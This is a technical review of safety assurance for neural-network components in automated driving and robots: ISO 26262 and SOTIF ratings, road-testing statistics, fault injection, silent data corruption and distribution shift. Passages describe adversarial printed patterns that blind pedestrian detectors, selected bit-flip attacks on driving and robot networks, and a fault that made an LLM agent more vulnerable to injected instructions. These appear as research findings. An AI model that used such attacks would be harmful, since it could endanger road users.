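Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a case in which hands-off driving software mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it. In their ISO 26262 analysis, they rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The digits add up to six, which gives QM. They use the same severity and controllability ratings in their SOTIF analysis. Because both are above zero, ISO 21448 requires them to assess the remaining risk.

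The difference comes almost entirely from the rules. Putze and colleagues describe the screening step in ISO 21448 as considering only whether severity and controllability are zero, without using exposure. *STEAM & MoSAFE* lists exposure at this step, but Abbaspour and colleagues' SOTIF table has no column for it. Of the 36 combinations of ratings in the ASIL table, 18 give QM, and all 18 have severity and controllability above zero. If the same ratings apply, a QM hazard from that table will always go on to further SOTIF analysis.

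The case therefore shows that a QM label does not rule out a SOTIF hazard, which also follows from the two sets of rules. Abbaspour and colleagues go further, concluding that AI components with a QM label can pose significant risks and that every AI perception component needs a full SOTIF assessment. The case is weak evidence for these broader conclusions because it includes no measurements of how often the software confuses the roads or how drivers react. Abbaspour and colleagues state that they assume, for the sake of discussion, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion.

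Changing the controllability class from C2 to C3 would also raise the hazard's rating from QM to ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that drivers may not know which road conditions the function needs, which is a reason to rate controllability worse. An optimistic hazard analysis may therefore be part of the problem. But even an ASIL A rating would not have dealt with the flaw in what the model had learned, because the measures it requires are aimed at faults. Screening every AI component for SOTIF hazards is sensible and takes little effort, and the result should determine whether a component needs the full assessment.

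The suggested requirements leave much work to do after the screening. The example acceptance target is 10⁻⁶ undesired events per km, and the road classifier is allowed one false classification in ten hours. At 100 km/h, that is one error in 1,000 km, so at most one error in a thousand may lead to an undesired event. Someone would still have to demonstrate that the proportion is this low, and it depends on how drivers behave once they have let go of the wheel.

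### No complete specification, and little use for code coverage

ISO 26262 assumes that developers fully specify what a software component should do and check each stage of the work against that specification. For a learned detector, a set of examples replaces much of the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that such a set is necessarily incomplete and that training is not a form of verification. The trained model will match its examples, within the limits of the model and the training algorithm, regardless of which cases the examples omit.

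The same paper suggests that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". Nobody can write down necessary and sufficient conditions for looking like a pedestrian, which is a large part of why developers use machine learning. They can still write partial rules, such as that every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. A program can then discard any taller "pedestrian" that the detector reports. This removes some false detections but does not help when the detector misses a person.

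With ordinary software, testers also measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have executed, so they can see which branches remain untested. This measure has little use for a typical image network, which performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one photograph of an empty car park can execute all of the code.

A gap in a learned detector's testing is more likely to be in the data. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends coverage metrics for training sets, so that developers can check whether they have enough images of conditions such as dusk and rain. These metrics are useful, but someone has to choose the factors, and the metrics will miss any that nobody thought of, such as luggage on bicycles. Even ten factors with five values each give almost 10 million combinations.

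Other techniques carry over better. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* sorts the standard's 34 techniques for individual software components by whether they suit machine learning. Closed-box tests still work, and so does fault injection, for example by breaking links in a network or changing its weights. Walkthroughs need adapting because reviewers cannot follow a network's reasoning as they would a program's. A rule against reusing variable names has no counterpart in a trained model. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* later reviewed each requirement in the standard's software part and proposed additional ones where it found gaps.

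*An Analysis of ISO 26262* also argues that the existing analysis of failures still applies to learned components because, like most software, they can fail only by producing a wrong output for some input. This is right about consequences, since the part of a fault tree above "pedestrian missed" stays the same whatever the cause. The difficulty is estimating the probability to enter at the bottom of the tree.

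### Errors that repeat

Hardware engineers can multiply the small failure probabilities of separate relays because those failures are largely independent. But a detector that misses an object in one camera frame is much more likely to miss it in the next, because the scene has barely changed a tenth of a second later.

Suppose a detector examines 10 images a second and misses a pedestrian in one image out of 10,000. The car can tolerate a few misses, but five in a row are dangerous. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be (10⁻⁴)⁵, or 10⁻²⁰. At 36,000 images an hour, this would happen about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ times per hour, or once every 300 billion years or so.

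Now suppose that after each miss, the next image has a 50% chance of being missed too, while the average stays at one miss in 10,000 images. Runs of five or more misses then occur about once every nine hours.

A third possibility is that the detector recovers quickly from ordinary misses, but once in 10,000 hours of driving it meets a scene in which it misses the pedestrian in every image. The rate of dangerous failures is then 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 10,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁸ for random hardware failures at ASIL D. In those 10,000 hours, the detector processes 360 million images and misses a pedestrian in about 36,000 of them. If the scene lasts three seconds, it accounts for only 30 of those misses, less than 0.1%, so the average miss rate hardly reveals the problem.

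*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* models a classifier's successive decisions as independent, describes this as "only approximate, at best", and uses further calculations to check how much the assumption matters. Requirements can also fail to account for dependence between successive decisions. Abbaspour and colleagues require their road classifier to be right 99% of the time, to make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and to update at least five times a second. One percent of ten hours is six minutes. If "one false classification" means one episode, a car could meet both accuracy requirements and still treat a country road as a motorway for six minutes without interruption.

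Identical copies of a detector fail together, so designers need channels that differ. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests using detectors with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement between them would reveal a possible error. The gain depends on how many errors they share. Suppose each of two detectors misses the pedestrian in one scene out of 10,000. If the misses are independent, both fail in one scene out of 100 million. If a tenth of the misses are shared, perhaps because neither training set contained loaded bicycles, both fail in one scene out of 100,000, a thousand times as often.

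ISO 21448 lets makers use redundancy to reduce testing, but Betschinske and colleagues stress that makers must first either show that the redundant channels share no weakness or include the dependence in their statistics. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low rates that matter. They also considered other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

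A gap in the training data affects every car that runs the same model, unlike a worn-out memory cell, which affects one car. The maker can also correct the gap in every car with a software update. But *An Analysis of ISO 26262* warns that retraining can produce a structurally different model, even from the same data, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

### How much road testing a claim needs

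If nobody can calculate the failure rate from the design, the obvious alternative is to drive and count. Suppose dangerous events occur at a constant rate r per hour and independently of each other. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, testers need a drive so long that a system with exactly that rate would get through it without an event only 5% of the time:

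e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Betschinske and colleagues show that the formula in ISO 21448 has this form. The same calculation works with distance in place of time.

| Claimed upper limit | Driving needed without a single event |
|---|---|
| One unintended braking in 200,000 km | 600,000 km |
| 10⁻⁶ undesired events per km | 3 million km |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
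| 10⁻⁸ dangerous events per hour | 300 million hours |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which used the death rate on American roads. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A thousand cars would have to run nonstop for 34 years to reach 300 million hours. That last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ASIL D limit applies to hardware failures and nobody has shown that human drivers meet it. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 27 times the ASIL D limit.

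Nor can a maker get around the requirement by accepting a few events. If the rules allow one event, the drive has to be about 4.7 / r instead of 3 / r. If the rules allow none and one occurs, the testers cannot simply drive further, since a bad system would then get extra chances to pass by luck. They may have to change the system and start again. The confidence level also matters. ISO 21448 prescribes none, and Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%, for which 1.1 / r is enough. Moving to 99% would multiply the distance by about 4.2. (They give a factor of 4.6, which would be correct for a starting level of 63%.)

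Computer scientists found this limit long before automated cars. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not quantify the reliability of life-critical software, because the tests would take far too long. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that has run for T hours without failing and about which nothing else is known. The chance that it will run for another T hours without failing is only about one half, so a thousand hours without failure are very weak evidence that it will run for a million more.

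Koopman (2018) argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* that the benefit of testing also depends on whether dangerous events share a common cause or have many rare ones. Suppose dangerous events occur at a total rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If they all have the same cause, engineers will find it after roughly 10,000 hours of testing and can remove it. If they instead have 10,000 different causes, each producing one event in 100 million hours, a million hours of testing would reveal about 100 events, nearly all with different causes. Correcting every one of these causes perfectly would reduce the rate by only about 1%. Engineers can therefore test and repair a car for years without making it much safer if the danger lies mostly in rare events.

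### Ways to need fewer miles

Manufacturers have several replies to these figures. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches, from statistical methods to simulation, and found that each had gaps in its method or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road tests. They describe their ratings as subjective, but Continental's automated-driving subsidiary funded the study, and a supplier would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

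Simulation is the most ambitious alternative. De Gelder and colleagues, as summarised by Betschinske and colleagues, propose that engineers list the scenarios in the system's operational design domain (ODD), estimate how often each occurs per hour, simulate the system's response and add up the expected number of accidents. A simulator can run a dangerous scenario a million times, so it is very good for studying area 2, the known hazardous scenarios. It is much less useful for area 3, the unknown ones, because engineers must first list the scenarios to simulate, usually from real driving. The simulated cameras and radar must also resemble the real ones. Researchers have also shown that a system that copes at two tested speeds does not always cope at the speeds between them, although engineers generally assume that it will.

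Another approach is to count more frequent events that precede the dangerous one. An emergency braking system may often predict a collision wrongly without braking. Testers can measure the rate of wrong predictions fairly quickly and multiply it by the probability that such a prediction leads to braking, which gives the rate of false braking. They still need evidence for that probability, which recordings from an older system could supply, but only if the makers can show that the new system produces the same kinds of wrong prediction. A related method extrapolates from near misses to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues report that one group needed much less driving to obtain results consistent with traffic statistics, though the estimates depended heavily on how the group measured a near miss.

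Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can take that knowledge into account. The analyst begins with a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the *prior*) and updates it with the test results. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, again gives a requirement of 3 / r. With another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, the requirement falls to about 1.9 / r. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, which puts more weight on very low failure rates. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way of turning earlier experience into a better one.

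Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful version. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a classifier meets its target, and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* finds that even this can give dangerously optimistic results if the records are too coarse, for example if they count a classifier's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. The paper also describes a proposal to use such calculations to release vehicles in stages, so that safe operation on a small scale provides evidence for the next step. This limits how many people bear the risk while there is little evidence, but it does not shorten the total distance that must be driven.

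Comparison with human drivers helps more because it sets a less demanding target than 10⁻⁸ per hour and lets assessors use frequent events. If human drivers have a certain type of crash once in a million miles, about 3 million miles without one would support a claim that the system is no worse. Waymo uses its crash rates in this way. The comparison has to cover similar roads and conditions. A low rate of minor crashes is also only indirect evidence about deaths, because a system could have fewer minor crashes than people do and still drive at full speed into a rare obstacle that any person would have seen.

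### Why an average does not limit an attack

All of these methods estimate how often a system fails in the traffic it ordinarily meets. In simplified form, the estimate is a sum over scenes:

failure rate = sum of (how often each scene occurs × whether the system fails in it)

A scene that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the expected number of accidents, even if the system always fails in it. Weighting scenes by how often they occur is the right way to count accidents. But someone who wants to cause a failure can choose the scene, so its frequency in ordinary traffic no longer matters.

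The computed pattern on the bicycle's printed panel, for example, has practically no chance of appearing on a road by accident. A fleet could drive 300 million hours without encountering it and correctly report a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The next day, somebody could print the panel and make the detector miss the person behind it, perhaps every time the car passes. The repeatability that makes ordinary errors dangerous also helps the attacker, who can test patterns on a copy of the detector at home. If a pattern works there, including at other angles and in other light, it should work on every car with the same detector.

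An analyst could include attacks in the average by estimating how often they happen. This works passably for crimes with a long and stable record, such as car theft, but badly for a new attack, whose frequency may rise from zero to thousands within days of somebody publishing the pattern.

This is why security analysts rate feasibility instead of frequency. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the limits of neural networks by both measures, but one entry mixes them. They give medium feasibility to an attack in which someone places an object the network has never seen in front of the car, and their reason is "rare input". Rarity is a good reason to expect few accidents with such an object, but it hardly hinders an attacker who can build one. By contrast, they rate the feasibility of slipping manipulated images into the training data as high because the images are easy to inject, which is a judgement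 about what an attacker can do and could not be derived from any amount of driving.

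## Experiments that break the computer running a neural network

Handbooks list how often a chip fails, but engineers also need to know how often a failure makes a car or robot move dangerously. They can usually work this out from the circuit diagram for a relay, but they have to test a chip running a network with millions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In *fault injection*, they deliberately corrupt a weight, an intermediate result (an *activation*) or a sensor reading, let the system run, and compare the outcome with that of a fault-free run. The outcome may be the network's output or, in a *closed-loop* test, the path of a vehicle that keeps reacting to its surroundings.

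*FaultGene* (2026) describes a closed-loop setup in which real driving hardware controls a simulated car. Its software flips bits in the registers of the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. It can also delay sensor data or shift a sensor's recorded position to simulate misalignment.

### One flipped bit

Computers often store a number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and 23 for the fraction, or mantissa. The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹. The format adds 127 to the exponent, so the computer stores 126, which is 01111110 in binary. The effect of an error depends on which bit flips:

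| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 2, so the highest bit of their exponent is 0. Flipping that bit adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^128. The network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so the product from the corrupted weight swamps the rest of the sum. A random flip in a 32-bit weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting this bit. A flip in any of the lowest 12 fraction bits changes the weight by less than 0.03%, which hardly ever matters.

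*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li et al., 2017), an early systematic study of such errors, found that a network's resilience depends on the number format, the values, the types of layer and how often the chip reuses a piece of data. The number format also mattered in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026), which studied networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. With weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, flipping a single exponent bit changed the robot's action by 38% of its typical size. With 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, 300 random flips changed it by about 0.5%.

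*Range restriction* is a defence against the enormous values that needs little extra computation. Engineers record the range of values that each layer produces on ordinary data, and the system then clips anything outside it. Ranger, a tool by Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021), uses this idea. The clipped value is still wrong, but the error is often small enough to have little effect on the network's output. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) builds a related defence into the chip's circuits, which detect and clear abnormally large results.

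### Random and selected faults in driving systems

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested two industrial driving systems in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. On DriveAV, the researchers corrupted the result of one randomly chosen GPU instruction in each of 2,400 runs. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, which a backup system should notice. None of the faults brought the car within a metre of an obstacle or out of its lane.

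They attribute this to masking. The system recalculates its commands many times a second from new sensor data, so an error in one calculation soon disappears. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands. In most situations, there is enough room for a brief mistake to be harmless.

This is useful evidence for an ISO 26262 calculation. By the rule of three from the previous section, 2,400 runs without a hazard give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.125% of such faults are hazardous. If the GPU had 1,000 FIT of these faults, they would contribute less than 1.25 of the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows. The estimate applies only to driving like the three motorway scenarios tested. The failure rate must also come from another source, because fault injection doesn't measure how often faults occur.

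Jha and colleagues then searched specifically for dangerous faults. They defined the car's safety margin as the free distance ahead minus its stopping distance, with a similar margin to each side. In one example, the car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second on a motorway and accelerating when another car cuts in and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can no longer stop in time.

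Each Apollo scenario had 98,400 candidate faults, because any of 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, could occur in any of 2,400 camera frames. Simulating them all, at nine minutes each, would take 615 days. Jha and colleagues instead trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving system affects the next, to predict the safety margin after a fault. In under four hours, it picked out 561 faults from three scenarios as safety-critical. Simulating those took another 54 hours, and 460 of them caused hazards.

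All 460 critical faults occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. In one scenario, the affected frames were those in which the system first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. In another, with no vehicle directly in front or behind, the search found no critical faults.

Jha and colleagues contrast the 561 faults with about 5,000 random injections over several weeks, which caused no hazards. The guided method is clearly much faster, but part of the contrast comes from the kind of fault. Many of the random injections were bit flips on NVIDIA's system, while the guided search replaced whole outputs of Apollo's software modules with extreme values. If they had drawn all 5,000 injections at random from the guided search's own list, about eight should have caused a hazard.

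Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, used a guided search to choose which bits to flip in a network's weights. The network was part of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, and predicted the car's path. They searched for the bits that changed this path most, for example towards the left or towards higher speed, and flipped two at a time. They ran the corrupted network in four simulated traffic scenarios, with 400 runs of the full method. In some tests, they introduced the fault at a random time, and in others they waited for a risky moment, such as when the car was close behind another and catching up.

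| Flipped bits | Time of the fault | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Risky moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing, probably because a corrupted weight stays in memory, so the fault is still present when a risky moment arrives. By contrast, the faults in Jha's guided search lasted for a single frame, and the same fault a few seconds earlier would have been harmless.

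The random tests in the table probably understate the harm accidental faults can do, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in them. The selected bits were mostly exponent and sign bits, but the random tests never included an exponent flip, such as the one that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Zhao and colleagues flip two bits because error-correcting memory can't repair such an error. The memory should still detect it, though, and the computer could then reload the weights or stop. Their results therefore apply to a computer that lacks such memory or keeps running after detecting the error.

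### Robots and language models

Gao and colleagues found the same difference between random and selected faults in robots. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot succeeded in 88% of attempts with intact weights and in 80% after 300 random flips. A handful of selected flips reduced its success to zero. The researchers also altered the weights of a real robot arm to imitate 100 flips. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, 16 with random faults and none with selected faults. The difference between 14 and 16 could easily be due to chance.

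Some parts of a robot's software tolerate more errors than others. Xie and colleagues tested an agent in the computer game Minecraft in which a language model plans the subtasks and a smaller controller chooses each movement. Both worked well with up to about one wrong bit in 10 million. Above that rate, the controller tolerated errors much better than the planner. The researchers trace the planner's weakness to a few unusually large activations in the language model, combined with the step that rescales activations afterwards.

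The purpose of that study was to save energy. Lowering a chip's voltage reduces its power use but causes more errors. Xie and colleagues cut the energy used for computation by 40.6% on average without reducing the agent's success. A designer of a battery-powered robot might therefore deliberately accept a certain rate of malfunctions. However, success in Minecraft is poor evidence that this would be safe, because a robot can hit someone and still complete its task.

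Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, ran language models that repeatedly choose an action and receive the result. In more than 4,300 of the 6,814 runs, they had flipped two bits of one random weight. On a set of smart-home commands, the share of correct answers fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. In another test, the models corrected 3% to 26% of badly formed commands after the commands failed, depending on the model.

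Some faults instead produced fluent answers and correctly formatted commands with the wrong content, such as a misread number. A format check would accept these commands. For a robot, such commands are probably worse than a crash, because a crash is easy to detect.

One fault also made a model more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in its input. Rubey and colleagues took a random fault that had caused one such attack to succeed and repeated the whole test with it. The share of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, but the model did its ordinary tasks about as well as before, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the problem. On average, however, random faults hardly changed the success rate of such attacks.

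### Silent data corruption

Fault injection imitates hardware errors, but some chips in data centres really do produce wrong results without any error signal. This is called *silent data corruption*. Ma, Pei and colleagues trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for this reason (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and Google reported one such error every week or two while training Gemini.

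A chip that calculates incorrectly is malfunctioning in the strict sense, but standard diagnostics often miss the defect. Error-correcting memory can't catch a wrong calculation. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defects can appear as a chip ages and can show up only with certain data. In that study, general stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

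*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) describes a detector that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. The incidents amount to about 510 FIT, or 50 times the ASIL D limit. The comparison is loose, since these chips train language models in data centres and most wrong results would not endanger anyone even in a car, but the count also omits any incidents the detector missed. According to an article from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, engineers can estimate the rate of radiation-induced errors with models and particle beams, but have no validated rate for silent corruption from defects.

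Silent corruption also casts doubt on the usual injection experiments. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Half of the corrupted values became zero, and only 1% became infinite or invalid, which software can easily catch. Among the rest, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often.

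Range restriction does not catch erroneous zeros, because zero is normally within the permitted range. One wrong zero may not matter, but defects in the control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processing block's output. These results show that flipping one random bit does not simulate a permanent defect well. They come from short arithmetic programs, however, so they don't show how often a neural network would mask the errors.

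Researchers often exclude such defects from their experiments. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of language models, considers only brief calculation errors, on the grounds that permanent faults are fairly easy to detect and that error-correcting codes handle memory faults. The claim that permanent faults are fairly easy to detect is hard to reconcile with the stress tests that missed most of the defective GPUs.

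### Where hardware faults and functional insufficiencies meet

A driving system can mask a brief hardware fault because it can correct the error when it processes the next image. New images don't help when the detector keeps missing the person pushing the loaded bicycle. Persistent hardware faults are an intermediate case. When Jha and colleagues forced Apollo to apply full throttle for 30 frames in a row, the car sometimes had no time to recover, although it always handled a single random fault.

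A corrupted weight can also behave much like a functional insufficiency. It may have no effect on an empty road and matter only when the camera captures something for which the network relies on that weight. The scene then acts as a triggering condition, even though the cause is a fault under ISO 26262. A memory check would detect the corruption, but not a gap in training.

Hardware defects during training can turn into functional insufficiencies. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) studies defective GPUs that disturb a language model's weights throughout its training. If the same happened to a pedestrian detector, the maker would install the damaged weights in every car, where the computers would work perfectly and pass every memory check.

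Injecting errors into the output of a software module helps in studying both malfunctions and failures of systems that work as designed. When Jha and colleagues delete an obstacle from Apollo's list, the rest of the system reacts the same way whether a bad memory cell or an unfamiliar bicycle caused the omission. The 68 dangerous frames therefore also show where a detector's mistakes would matter most. But the experiment cannot reveal which objects the detector will miss. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, needed rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians to find such cases. A detector with no hardware fault failed their requirement in 31 of 100 simulated runs.

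In all these experiments, people chose the faults and the scenes. A complete search of Apollo's 98,400 candidate faults per scenario would still cover only 41 types of fault in that one scenario. If the simulator contains no loaded bicycles, the search will miss any fault that matters only when one appears.

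## Experiments that change the operating conditions

Experimenters study how a learned controller fails on a computer that works correctly by changing the scene. They add fog, move a camera or put a familiar object in a new place, then run the same model and compare the outcome with an unchanged run. Fault-injection experiments use the same design, but these changes cause failures much more often than random bit flips do.

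### How a correct calculation gives a wrong answer

Training adjusts a detector's weights until its outputs match the labels on the training images. The detector can learn any pattern that separates the labels. If every pedestrian in the images has two visible legs, a detector that responds to legs scores as well in training as one that responds to people. But it can miss a person whose legs are hidden behind shopping bags on a bicycle, even though the computer does every calculation correctly.

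Operating conditions can differ from the training data in several ways. Fog, glare or a new camera position changes how familiar things look. A bicycle hung with bags may be a new kind of object. Familiar things can also appear in new arrangements, such as a person lying on the road or traffic cones in the opposite lane. It matters which kind of change an experiment tests, because a remedy for fog may not help with misplaced cones.

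A model may also give its wrong answer with great confidence. A typical classifier computes a score for each class it knows and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, the confidence in the first is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the two scores. Suppose a network tells clear road from obstacles by brightness, and an ordinary stretch of road gives d = 2, or 88% confidence in "clear road". Sunlight on the side of a wet lorry then produces three times the brightness, and d rises to 6. The confidence in "clear road" becomes 99.8%, although no training image looked like this. Real networks combine many features, but their last step often works in this way. The percentage depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between known classes, and an unfamiliar input can lie very far from it.

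Such a classifier also has no category for "something else". A detector that does not recognise the person with the shopping bags assigns that part of the image to the background, possibly with high confidence. Developers can check that answers with 99% confidence are right 99 times in 100, but the result holds only for images like the ones they used. Pavlitska and colleagues note that networks can assign high confidence even to outputs that break physical laws, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.

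### Small errors that grow

A controller's mistake changes its next input, unlike a photograph classifier's. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of good drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. One small error puts the car half a metre to the side, where the view matches nothing in the recordings. The next error is then more likely and takes the car further from the middle.

This method of copying an expert's recorded actions is called *imitation learning*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its worst-case bound grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses wrongly in the situations an expert encounters, and T the number of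 steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With an error rate ε of 0.001 and T = 100 steps, compounding errors can cause up to ten extra wrong steps on average. Without compounding, the average would be Tε, or 0.1.

The figure of 10 describes an extreme case. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps is compatible with a 10% chance of error at the first step and none later. If the learner never recovers from that first error, it gets all 100 steps wrong, and 0.1 × 100 is 10. Other assumptions give lower figures:

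| Assumption | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each error affects only its own step | 0.1 |
| Each error costs five steps before the controller recovers | about 0.5 |
| Errors start with equal probability at every step, with no recovery | about 4.9 |
| All errors start at the first step, with no recovery | 10 |

The bound is therefore loose wherever the controller can recover quickly. It also becomes useless on long tasks, because a controller cannot make more than T mistakes in T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. With an error rate ε of 0.001, the two are equal at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds for a controller that makes ten decisions a second.

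The theory also fits machines less well than it may seem to. A steering angle is continuous, so a network almost never copies the expert's angle exactly. If every deviation counts as an error, ε is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful limit. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) observes that the more reassuring results in the literature come from settings not well suited to control.

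Ross and Bagnell's later work with Gordon introduced a remedy called *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, an expert labels the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the developers add these examples to the training data and train again. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where ε now refers to the situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that consulting the expert in this way doesn't help in the worst case. The results are compatible because u depends on whether the expert can undo the mistake. It is small if the expert can recover quickly, as a driver can after drifting half a metre off-centre, but proportional to T if the mistake is permanent, as when a robot drops a glass.

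Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario, where letting a flawed learner act is harmless. Letting one drive on a motorway could injure people.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a simpler measure that robot developers also use, in which the model plans a block of actions and executes all of them before it processes another image. With ten actions per block, the model makes only ten decisions in 100 steps, so errors have fewer opportunities to compound. But during each block, the robot does not react to a hand that enters its path.

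### Driving planners in changed weather

The usual way to test how a system handles changes in appearance is a *corruption benchmark*. Researchers take recordings with known correct answers and add noise, blur or artificial weather at several levels of strength. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) names ImageNet-C for photographs and RoboBEV and Robo3D for driving perception as the main examples.

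If a planner does badly on real recordings of rainy drives in another city, either the rain or the streets could be responsible. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by using an image generator to redraw 2,304 real driving scenes. They gave each scene ten new appearances, including heavy snow, sunset, motion blur and the look of an old photograph, but kept the road and other vehicles in place. They then tested three *end-to-end planners*, networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

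| Planner | Score, original images | Score, changed images | Points lost in the collision sub-score, original | Points lost in the collision sub-score, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The overall scores fell by only 6% to 10%, but the points lost for at-fault collisions more than doubled for every planner. GTRS-Dense also made less progress along its route, so part of its lower score reflects slower driving, which is often the right response to snow.

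These results are good evidence that appearance alone can mislead a planner, provided that the generator kept every pedestrian in the same position. They probably understate the danger on a real drive, because the test checks only one planned path per scene, so the car never reaches the unfamiliar positions its own errors would lead it to.

Tests on nuScenes-C, a set of recorded drives with 27 types of corruption at five strengths, also show more collisions in bad weather. The planner in *DIVER* (2025) collides on 0.05% of its planned paths in clear conditions, 0.09% in snow, 0.15% in rain and 0.21% in fog. But the exact figures are not very reliable. *DIVER* reports a collision rate of 0.17% in snow for an older planner, SparseDrive, while *GraphWorld* (2026) reports 0.30%. This gap is larger than many of the improvements reported for new planners.

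Relative measures can mislead as well. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) compares collisions with and without corruption and reports values of up to 907.69% in extreme weather. OpenEMMA, a language-based driving model, already collides so often in clear conditions that corruption can't make it much worse. Its values therefore stay below 100% throughout, which would normally suggest a very robust system.

### Familiar objects in new places

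Better vision would not prevent every failure of this kind. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a planner that had learned by imitating a rule-based expert program. The planner needs no cameras because the CARLA driving simulator gives it the correct position of every relevant object, so its mistakes come from planning.

The planner had learned in training to steer around roadworks in its lane. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, its planned path still swerved as if they were in its own lane. When they removed the cones and left only the warning sign, the planned path led straight into the sign. The planner had learned to react to the cones, which in training always stood behind the sign.

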